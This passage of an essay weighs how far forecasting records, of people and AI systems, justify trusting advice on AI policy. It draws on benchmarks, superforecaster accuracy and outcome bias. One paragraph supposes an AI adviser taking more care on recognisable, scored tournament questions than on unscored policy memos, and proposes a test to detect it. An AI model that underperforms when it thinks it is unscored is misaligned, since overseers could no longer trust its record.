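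The revised plan averaged 124 points and 3.75 cities, compared with 102 points and 1.75 cities for the original. Yet Opus had forecast the original plan's result badly, expecting 155 points and giving only a 10% chance to a score below 132. The plan's four runs scored between 83 and 111. The advice was useful because Opus had noticed a mistake in how the player understood the problem.

In the second case, Sol gave only a 7% chance that a civilization would lose a city within 20 turns, and the civilization lost none under any version of the plan. But Sol recommended more defenses and earlier tax increases. The player went further than Sol advised, which slowed research and left the civilization with about 172 points instead of 180.

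Four runs are too few to establish that this was a good forecast followed by bad advice, although it looks that way. A 7% risk would not occur in any of the four runs about three-quarters of the time, and losing a city might have meant losing far more than eight points. The researchers chose both cases afterwards because they were interesting, so the cases don't show how often such things happen.

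CivWorldBench resembles governance more closely than share recommendations do, because the adviser has to consider how rivals will respond and the advice can change what happens. Researchers can also replay the same moment in Freeciv without the advice, a comparison that real policy doesn't allow. But the game supplies the goal, so the test involves no disagreement about values. Its other civilizations don't lobby or look for loopholes, and 20 turns is a short time to judge a strategy. Li and colleagues warn that success in the benchmark does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

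The advisers' ranking may also depend on the player. All the advice went to one model, which could misinterpret it or, as with Sol's precautions, exaggerate it.

### Judging proposals

Some tests score AI systems on choices closer in subject to governance, but these choices have no outcome to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, much as an adviser to a government research fund would. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept the 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong opinions.

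Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing.

The scores may underestimate what the models can do. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. A more serious limit is that the test measures agreement with experts. A model would lose the point for preferring a proposal that the experts disliked, even if the proposal later succeeded. *TASTE* also doesn't score the models' forecasts, so it can't show whether better forecasters are better judges.

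*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a related problem when AI systems scored research proposals on 20 questions. Some gave scores close to the average of a human panel but ranked the proposals differently. A judge who gives every proposal about 6 out of 10 will often be close to the panel's score but won't help anyone choose between proposals. A forecaster who gives every event the same average probability has the same weakness.

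Predicting what experts will do is also different from advising them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with human papers from 2026. The models chose tasks and methods similar to those in the papers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

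Scoring proposals by whether they match what researchers went on to do is partly a test of forecasting, and it tests advice poorly if the whole field is neglecting something important. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst in the expert reviews, which suggests that most were weak rather than overlooked. But the experts were judging which ideas would succeed before anyone had tried them.

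The finding about presentation may matter most to a minister. An AI adviser's proposal can read almost as well as an expert's but be less likely to work, so good writing is a poor reason to trust it.

### Picking ventures and advising businesses

Forecasting and advice are almost the same task when someone else has listed the options and only one result matters. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a tournament in which language models and people predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the answer. The best models ranked the projects more accurately than experienced managers and trained investors did.

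Someone who wanted to back popular projects could use such a ranking as advice. The founder of a project near the bottom would learn only that it was likely to fail, not whether to lower the price, change the product or give up. Most governance advice is for people who, like the founder, have to decide what to do. For example, a minister could be told which of 30 countries will have the fewest AI incidents and still not know which law to pass.

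*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could consult an AI mentor, based on GPT-4, through WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no clear difference to revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, but those whose businesses had been struggling did worse with it.

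The trial used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, and didn't score its forecasts. But the trial measured what happened to people who received the advice, which almost no other studies of AI advisers have done. It also showed that the same adviser can help one client and harm another. The same AI system, with the same forecasting record, might help a ministry with experienced staff and mislead a ministry without them.

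A similar trial could test the link between forecasting and advice directly. Researchers could score several AI systems on forecasts about small businesses, assign the systems to businesses at random and see whether the businesses advised by better forecasters did better. Detecting a 10% gain in profits would take about 1,600 businesses for each adviser if the standard deviation of profits equaled their mean, though data on earlier profits would reduce that number.

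A test closer to governance could involve towns deciding how to use AI in public services. Towns face many similar decisions, and some results, such as costs and complaints, appear within a year. This test would involve officials, voters and conflicting aims, which the stock market and Freeciv lack, but it wouldn't assess advice about preventing a rare national disaster.

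## How much a forecasting record should raise trust

Until somebody runs such a trial, a minister choosing an adviser has to guess how closely forecasting and good advice go together. The guess can still be an explicit one, and it needs three numbers:

- **The forecasting score** is how far the adviser's record is above average, in standard deviations. About 2% of people are two or more standard deviations above average, roughly the share that the Good Judgment Project named superforecasters.
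- **The correlation** describes how closely true forecasting skill goes with the quality of advice. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.
- **The reliability** of the record is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences in skill, not luck.

The expected quality of the advice, also in standard deviations, is then:

forecasting score × correlation × √reliability

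The square root appears because a score reflects both skill and luck, and the score's correlation with skill is the square root of its reliability.

Suppose the correlation between forecasting skill and advice skill is 0.4, and the reliability of the forecasting record is 0.6. An adviser whose record is two standard deviations above average should be 2 × 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.62 standard deviations above average in advice, where 0.77 is the square root of the reliability. If both skills follow a bell curve, this adviser has a 74% chance of giving better advice than the median adviser. The chance of being at least two standard deviations above average in advice is 7%, compared with 2% for an adviser picked at random. This adviser would give better advice than someone with no record about two times in three.

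The next table keeps the forecasting score at two standard deviations and changes the other assumptions.

| Correlation | Reliability | Expected quality of advice | Chance of being above the median | Chance of being equally outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 62% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 74% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 81% | 10% |
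| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 85% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 94% | 17% |

The correlation matters more than the reliability. Halving the correlation halves the expected quality, while halving the reliability cuts it by only 29%. Even a record with no luck in it would raise the expected quality only to 0.80.

### What the evidence says about each number

Tournament organizers can measure reliability by scoring the same forecasters on two sets of questions. They learn fairly little from one season. Astral Codex Ten reports that partway through the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, only two people and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Preseen's system had dropped from third to fortieth. Even a team's score is noisy. The p-value Wilson gives for the summer contest between Pros and bots implies that either team would have needed to lead by about six points for a statistically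 clear win, but the actual gap was 0.26.

A forecasting record becomes more reliable as the number of questions grows. If we assume that a season of 50 questions has a reliability of 0.3, a standard formula from test theory gives 0.6 for 175 questions and 0.9 for about 1,050. A reliability of 0.6 is therefore fair for someone who has forecast for several seasons, but too generous for someone who has had one good season.

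The evidence constrains the correlation much less. The studies of stock analysts and company managers found links that were mostly positive but small, and CivWorldBench compared only four advisers. None of these studies involved advice on governance. The figure of 0.4 is therefore a guess, and 0.1 or 0.6 would be hard to rule out. The correlation also depends on who is being compared. If every candidate on a shortlist already forecasts well, the differences between their scores are small and will be a weaker guide to the quality of their advice.

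The formula also leaves out how much good advice is worth. If most advisers would recommend nearly the same law, choosing one who is 0.62 standard deviations better makes little practical difference.

### From one subject to another

A minister seeking advice on AI may be looking at a record of forecasts mostly about elections and wars. Suppose skill at forecasting politics has a correlation of 0.5 with skill at forecasting AI, and improves advice on AI only through that skill. The expected quality of the advice then falls from 0.62 to 0.31, and its chance of being above the median falls from 74% to 62%.

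Forecasts seem less trustworthy in some subjects than in others. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

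AI has been difficult to forecast for people with excellent records on other subjects. The 2022 tournament on existential risk also asked its 169 superforecasters and experts about short-term progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
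|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Because AI improved at all four tasks together, the result is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

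Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved. On clean energy, both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters less so. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, against the experts' 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters apparently expected less change than the experts in both fields, which helped them on clean energy and hurt them on AI. A good record may partly reflect a habit that suits the questions, and a minister can't tell from the score alone whether that habit will suit the next subject.

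Newer forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so their errors were mainly about AI's capabilities and revenue.

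Todd also examines his own mistakes. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise when it doubles at a steady rate, since going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

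People forecast more accurately over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in a survey about 2025 benchmarks was 40% for FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were also fairly close on two other tests, though they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

Expecting rapid progress isn't a skill in itself. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025, but none did. The Millennium Problems are famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

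Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Experts were no better at predicting this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a result like this, and he himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which asked about an AI working alone, had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters.

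Some low forecasts had more to do with the question's rules than with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2027. The question required the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the median for both experts and superforecasters on the same panel. A solution from September 2026 can't satisfy the two-year rule by the end of 2027, so his 2% will probably earn a nearly perfect Brier score. A minister who read the 2% as the chance that AI would be capable of such mathematics by then would have been badly misled.

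For AI policy, a record of forecasting AI deserves more weight than a longer record of forecasting elections. The forecasts in that record should also look about as far ahead as the ones the advice depends on. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, so their accuracy gives a minister little help in choosing between those views.

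### Skill that depends on feedback

Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, is often asked after his talks whether this work will make AI safe. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, he argues that people take his answers too seriously. A good research record is only weak evidence of good views on strategy.

Nanda's main reason is that researchers learn fairly soon from experiments that an idea is wrong, whereas someone with a mistaken view of AI strategy may never see enough evidence to abandon it. Some people do well with frequent corrections and much worse without them. Strategy also requires knowledge that nobody selects researchers for, such as what governments are likely to do and how much AI companies would pay for safety. He considers repeated groundbreaking research better evidence than one success, but even that doesn't show that a person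 can tell which goals will matter.

Nanda was writing about research records, but the point about feedback applies at least as strongly to forecasting tournaments, which score people on hundreds of questions. The point about knowledge applies less to forecasters, because good political forecasters have had to learn how governments behave. I would be surprised if a forecasting record were worse evidence than a research record for advice about laws.

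Nanda told readers that he had not found a much better way to judge strategic views than to look for people with a good record of non-trivial predictions. One reader, who works on AI policy, thought this was an acceptable rule of thumb but pointed out that many strategic questions take a long time to resolve. The same reader said that good strategists had often spotted something important years before it became relevant, and Nanda replied that this was a special case of a good forecasting record. Tournaments don't measure this, because they only score forecasts on questions that someone has already written. An examiner could look for early warnings in an adviser's dated writings, but would also have to count the warnings that came to nothing, to avoid giving credit to someone who warned about everything.

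A forecasting record can be weak evidence and still be worth using. If forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.4 with the quality of advice, and the record measures that skill with a reliability of 0.6, the record accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the quality of advice. But it could be better evidence than anything else the minister has.

### The argument over Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the argument that AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he considered that outcome nearly certain. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than those of others who had thought hard about the subject, because his predictions had a mixed record at best and were often overconfident.

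Garfinkel gave several examples. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he imagined a few programmers building such an AI through new insights and very little computing power. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples to show one kind of mistake.

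In the discussion under the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often avoided large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still take his ideas seriously. Ngo argued that experts are mainly useful for showing which ideas deserve attention, and that few decisions would change if a probability were wrong by a factor of two.

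Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that probabilities matter a lot to people who have to spend money now. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic helps in only one possible future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it helps in half of possible futures, so the same work is 5,000 times as valuable.

Which of them is right depends on the decision threshold. If the true risk is 30% and the minister's threshold is 20%, a forecast of 60% does no harm, as Ngo would expect, but a forecast of 15% leads the minister to drop the rule.

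Ngo and Shah also guessed how well various signs indicate the good that an expert's advice will do.

| Sign | How easy it is to judge (Shah) | How well it tracks future impact (Shah) | How well it tracks future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 for calibration, 3/10 for being right about the direction |
| A coherent view of the world | 3/10 | 2/10 | 5/10 |
| What the expert's past advice would have achieved | 1/10 | 7/10 | no figure |

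These are rough guesses made in an online argument, but they show why people keep returning to predictions. Past advice is a better sign than past predictions, but Shah thinks it is very hard to judge. Ngo gives the hypothetical example of a futurist who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that nobody can affect the future. That person could have an excellent forecasting record and no useful advice. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) therefore proposed combining different experts' recommendations instead of averaging their probabilities.

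Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's errors against his contributions, but he still thought that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some may be early because they were too confident before the evidence arrived. This suggests that a minister should read pioneers for problems and options that others have missed, and get probabilities from people with better forecasting records.

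### When the record stops mattering

A record is useful because the minister can't check everything the adviser says. Rice observes in *Epistemic deference* that deferring to someone seems to require not knowing the full story, because once a person understands the arguments, the speaker's authority is irrelevant. If an adviser says that approval is the better choice at a 30% risk, the minister can check this by comparing 100p with 50p + 10, without relying on the adviser's record.

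As Rice notes, the full story includes the reasoning of people who disagree, so a minister who finds one side's argument convincing may not have finished checking. More often, the minister can check only part of the advice. Suppose an examiner tests the adviser directly, for example on framing and finding options, and the adviser scores exactly average. Suppose also that luck on the test is unrelated to luck in forecasting. If the test is as reliable as the forecasting record, the record's contribution falls from 0.62 to 0.26. If the test has a reliability of 0.9, the contribution falls to 0.07, so a good direct test of advice makes the forecasting record almost redundant.

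### Does a bad record count for more than a good one?

In the formula, good and bad records have equal and opposite effects, so an adviser two standard deviations below average in forecasting should be 0.62 standard deviations below average in advice. There are two reasons to think a bad record should count for more.

Good advice may need several skills at once. Suppose that 80% of advisers forecast well enough, that half have good judgment in other respects, and that advice is good only when both are true. If the skills are independent, 40% of advisers give good advice. Learning that an adviser forecasts well enough raises the chance of good advice to 50%, while learning the opposite lowers it to zero. Zero is too low, since a wrong forecast can still fall on the right side of the threshold for a decision, but evidence of poor forecasting should still lower trust more than evidence of good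 forecasting raises it.

The other reason is that a confident mistake is unusually informative. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 50% chance that forecasters are calibrated about AI and a 50% chance that the events they rate at 5% really have a 20% chance of happening. When one of those events happens, as with the Millennium Problem, the probability that they underestimate AI rises from 50% to 80%. If the event doesn't happen, the probability falls only to 46%.

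A minister also has reasons to forgive some forecasting errors. Punishing every error will leave the minister with advisers who say nothing definite, because those who never make a checkable prediction have no bad record. A consistent bias is also easy to correct. Todd finds that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what AI company leaders expected within six months would have done pretty well. A minister should worry more about an adviser whose errors are large and inconsistent in direction, or who has never acknowledged them.

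### What is different about an AI adviser

An AI system can build a forecasting record quickly. At the $8 that Alexander's forecast cost, 1,050 questions would cost about $8,400, while a person answering 50 a season would need 21 seasons. But raising the record's reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the expected quality of advice only from 0.62 to 0.76. The minister can use more forecasts to estimate more precisely how well a system forecasts, but not how closely forecasting skill correlates with the quality of advice.

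The link between forecasting skill and good advice may be weaker for AI systems than for people. A person who forecasts well has usually read widely and learned to think carefully, which should help with advice. But a company can raise an AI system's forecasting score by training it on forecasting questions or giving it a better search program, without improving its ability to frame a problem. The correlation is uncertain even among people, and nobody should assume that it holds for AI systems.

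The record also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus estimated that the research software built around models improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. An official who asks the plain chatbot for advice is therefore using a system that forecasts less well than the one with the record. When the developer updates the model, its forecasts will probably improve, but its advice could get better or worse. A ministry can keep using the old version, or test the new one for a few weeks on fresh questions.

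Effort is harder to check. A tournament question is easy to recognize from its exact wording and closing date, so a system might work harder on it than on a vague request for policy advice that nobody will score. An examiner could test for this by asking for a memo on licensing that includes an estimate of how many new models companies will release by March. If the system's estimates in such memos are consistently worse than its answers to the same questions in a tournament, it takes less care with its advice than its record suggests. The test would still miss carelessness in parts of the memo that can't be scored.

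### What the record vouches for

Cotton-Barratt (2022) points out in *Deferring* that people can defer on questions of fact or on what to do. A forecasting record mostly supports deferring on questions of fact, and it supports some parts of a recommendation much better than others.

| Part of the advice | How far a strong record vouches for it | What the minister should do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecasts on the same subject and over a similar period | a long way, if it covers hundreds of questions | use the probability |
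| Forecasts on a new subject or many years ahead | a little | look for a record in that subject and correct for known biases |
| The effect of a policy | a little | ask for trials or evidence from similar laws |
| Framing the problem | very little | ask the adviser what else the problem could be, and test the answer |
| The list of options | very little | combine lists from several advisers |
| Values | not at all | supply them, after asking the people affected |
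| Acting when the odds are unclear | partly, because a calibrated forecaster should know when to be unsure | ask how the advice changes across the plausible range |

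## Where forecasting skill and good advice are confused

A minister who accepts all of this may still forget it when the adviser is famous for a correct prediction. People confuse forecasting skill with good advice in several ways, and these mistakes can help people who fear AI as easily as people who doubt that it is dangerous.

### Borrowing authority from a good prediction

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with him. He had foreseen training runs that cost over $100 million, a fight between the US and China over chips, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and AI assistants arriving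 in 2026. But he had also expected a flood of AI propaganda, an internet split between liberal and conservative technology, and an end to the chip shortage in 2024. He says he got lucky with the exact years of the predictions that came true.

This record of forecasting AI is impressive, but less so on how political groups, companies and chip factories would respond to AI. Advice on governance depends heavily on those responses.

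In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the resulting systems. In their announcement, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland say that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions have held up well and that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform. Those records are good reasons to read their forecast, which Vice President JD Vance said he had read.

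*AI 2027* was not presented as advice. A footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a LessWrong exchange, says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, and adds: "We emphatically are not doing this." The same team published its main policy proposal in July 2026 in a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that this scenario "is not a prediction, it's a recommendation". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the US and China.

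*Plan A* assumes that governments do what it recommends, so it is not evidence that they would. Kokotajlo also told the podcast that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the plan until the US and China reach a deal. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely. This is a political judgment, and his success in predicting how language models would develop is weak evidence for it. A better test is what he calls "scenario scrutiny", writing out how a plan would unfold and looking for the point where it fails.

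Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) combined a forecast with advice in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were responding to an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They wrote that if AI able to replace the best human AI researchers is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Their forecasting record supports some steps of this argument much better than others.

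| Step | Kind of claim | Support from the authors' record |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | plain forecast about AI | a fair amount |
| Companies are not on track to make such an AI do what people want | technical judgment | a little |
| China could probably steal the method for training it | forecast about security | a little |
| A pause followed by an international agreement would make things better | causal forecast and weighing of values | very little |

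Even the first row needs some caution. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the group now inferred from METR's figures. The group reported this miss itself and listed possible explanations. It also stated its intermediate steps, so readers can dispute each one. It would be a mistake to cite the group's record as if it covered the last row.

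Leopold Aschenbrenner's work shows how little the forecast determines the policy advice. He too is a former OpenAI researcher, and his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* also argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. But he urged the US to stay ahead of China, and he expected the government to take over the leading AI projects. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, credits him on several points about money and electricity. He had also argued against building the most important data centers in the Gulf, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" The post reports that a huge data center is under construction there and that in November 2025 the US government authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

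He was right about electricity and misjudged what the government would do, but neither result shows whether his warning was good advice. The government might not have followed it even if it was good. Two people with similar AI timelines have recommended different policies, one a deal with China and the other a race against it, so a correct prediction about AI can't settle which policy is better. Likewise, a skeptic who correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP by 2026 has not shown that an approval rule is unnecessary.

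The halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality influence every other judgment of a person. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the management scholar Jerker Denrell (2013) gives the example of a chief executive who has a great success in one industry and is then paid a very large sum to repeat it in another. When an adviser has made a successful prediction, a minister can guard against the halo effect by asking which step of the advice that prediction tested.

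### One famous hit

A correct prediction isn't always good evidence of forecasting skill. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme events are rare, so people who take all the evidence into account seldom predict them. People who overreact to a signal predict them often, and therefore make many of the correct predictions.

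As an invented example, suppose a severe AI incident happens in 5% of years. A warning sign appears in 80% of the years with an incident and 20% of the years without one. The chance of an incident is then 17% after a sign and about 1% otherwise. A careful forecaster gives those probabilities, while an excitable one says 90% after every sign and about 1% otherwise.

| Forecaster | Brier score when a sign and an incident both occur | Average Brier score over all years |
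|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Excitable | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The excitable forecaster appears to have predicted 80% of incidents, but has an average score almost four times worse. Journalists will probably interview this forecaster after an incident and forget the false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to predict one every time.

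Denrell and Fang found the pattern they expected in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. In the survey's interest rate and inflation forecasts, the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme results (six) was the least accurate overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues did not. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

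A post on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects that the survey data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. The criticism is fair because three years contain few economic surprises, and one analyst's six hits could be unusual luck. The model's logic doesn't depend on those years, but the size of the effect might differ in other data.

A bold forecaster can also be a good one. Suppose a third forecaster has found a much better warning sign, which appears in 80% of the years with an incident but only 1% of the others. After seeing the sign, this forecaster would be right to put the chance of an incident at about 81%. The third forecaster and the excitable one each call 80% of incidents, so one correct call can't distinguish them. We can tell them apart by their false alarms, because in a century the excitable forecaster will have about 19 and the third about one.

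A minister should therefore ask how many equally bold predictions the person has made and how the others turned out. Kokotajlo does fairly well on this test because he wrote down many predictions in one place and has publicly discussed his misses, although he concedes that his predictions about chip factories were too vague to score properly. Someone known only for predicting a single AI disaster, or the failure of a single AI company, would do badly.

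### Judging advice by how things turned out

People also judge decisions by results that nobody could have known in advance. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed this in five experiments. In one, 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions. A man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision higher when he lived than when he died, although every other detail was the same.

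In another experiment, 40 students judged a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300.

| Decision | Scale | Rating after the better result | Rating after the worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician operates | −3 to 3 | 0.85 (patient lives) | −0.05 (patient dies) |
| Man gambles | −30 to 30 | 7.5 (wins $300) | −6.5 (wins nothing) |
| Man takes the $200 | −30 to 30 | 15.1 (the gamble would have lost) | 9.3 (the gamble would have won) |

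Knowing about the bias didn't remove it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether results should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still favored decisions that had turned out well.

The last experiment most closely resembles choosing an adviser. In it, 111 students imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew how many red cards were in the second. In one version, the other student drew from the second deck and then from the half-red one. Some participants read that both cards were red and others that neither was, and each said whether they would let this student choose for them again.

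| Result | More willing than before | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The unlucky student had made the better decisions. A black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch to the other deck, and a red card is a reason to stay. Participants trusted the student who had chosen worse because that student had won.

The medical experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the bias again.

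Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. A death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Some people treat luck as a personal trait, and one participant wrote that a good result showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions". People may also be overusing a sensible rule, that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when nobody knows what the decision maker knew. This rule matters for governance because outsiders rarely see everything an adviser saw. But one result is usually weak evidence, as the example of the minister's three quiet years showed.

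Outcome bias could favor either side of the AI debate. If the risk of an incident within three years is 30%, an adviser who opposes the approval rule has a 70% chance of looking wise at the end of that period, even though the rule had the lower expected loss. If an incident occurs, the public may praise whoever demanded the strictest rule, however badly designed it was. People will call Aschenbrenner's warning brilliant if spies steal a valuable model from a data center in the Gulf, and may call it alarmist if five years pass without a theft, though the quality of the warning is the same in both cases.

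The remedy is to ask what the adviser should have recommended given what anyone could have known at the time. This is easier if the adviser wrote down the options, probabilities and reasons when giving the advice. Baron and Hershey remark that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. Reviewing a few successful policies too would show which advisers had merely been lucky.

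### Rejecting advice because the date was wrong

The opposite error is to throw out good advice because a forecast missed. Readers could easily make this error with *AI 2027* because its title contains a year, but that year was never the whole team's central estimate. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff in AI had moved to 2028 before publication, that other members expected it later, and that readers could think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Adding details makes a story less likely to be entirely right. One with 20 independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of being right about all of them.

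Many people missed these qualifications. In a January 2026 post, summarized in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the group corrected media reports about its later dates and said it had never been confident of 2027. A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

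In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group estimated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Anyone who rejected the group's policy ideas when its dates moved later, and accepted them when the dates moved earlier, was judging the ideas by the forecasts, though their merit depends mostly on other things.

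How much the date matters depends on the policy. In the earlier example, a new capability raises the three-year risk from 5% to 60%. Suppose the adviser's date is wrong by two years. The moratorium here costs 28 and cuts the risk by 90%.

| Policy | Loss from starting two years too early | Loss from starting two years too late |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5 | 13.3 |
| Moratorium | 15.7 | 17.3 |

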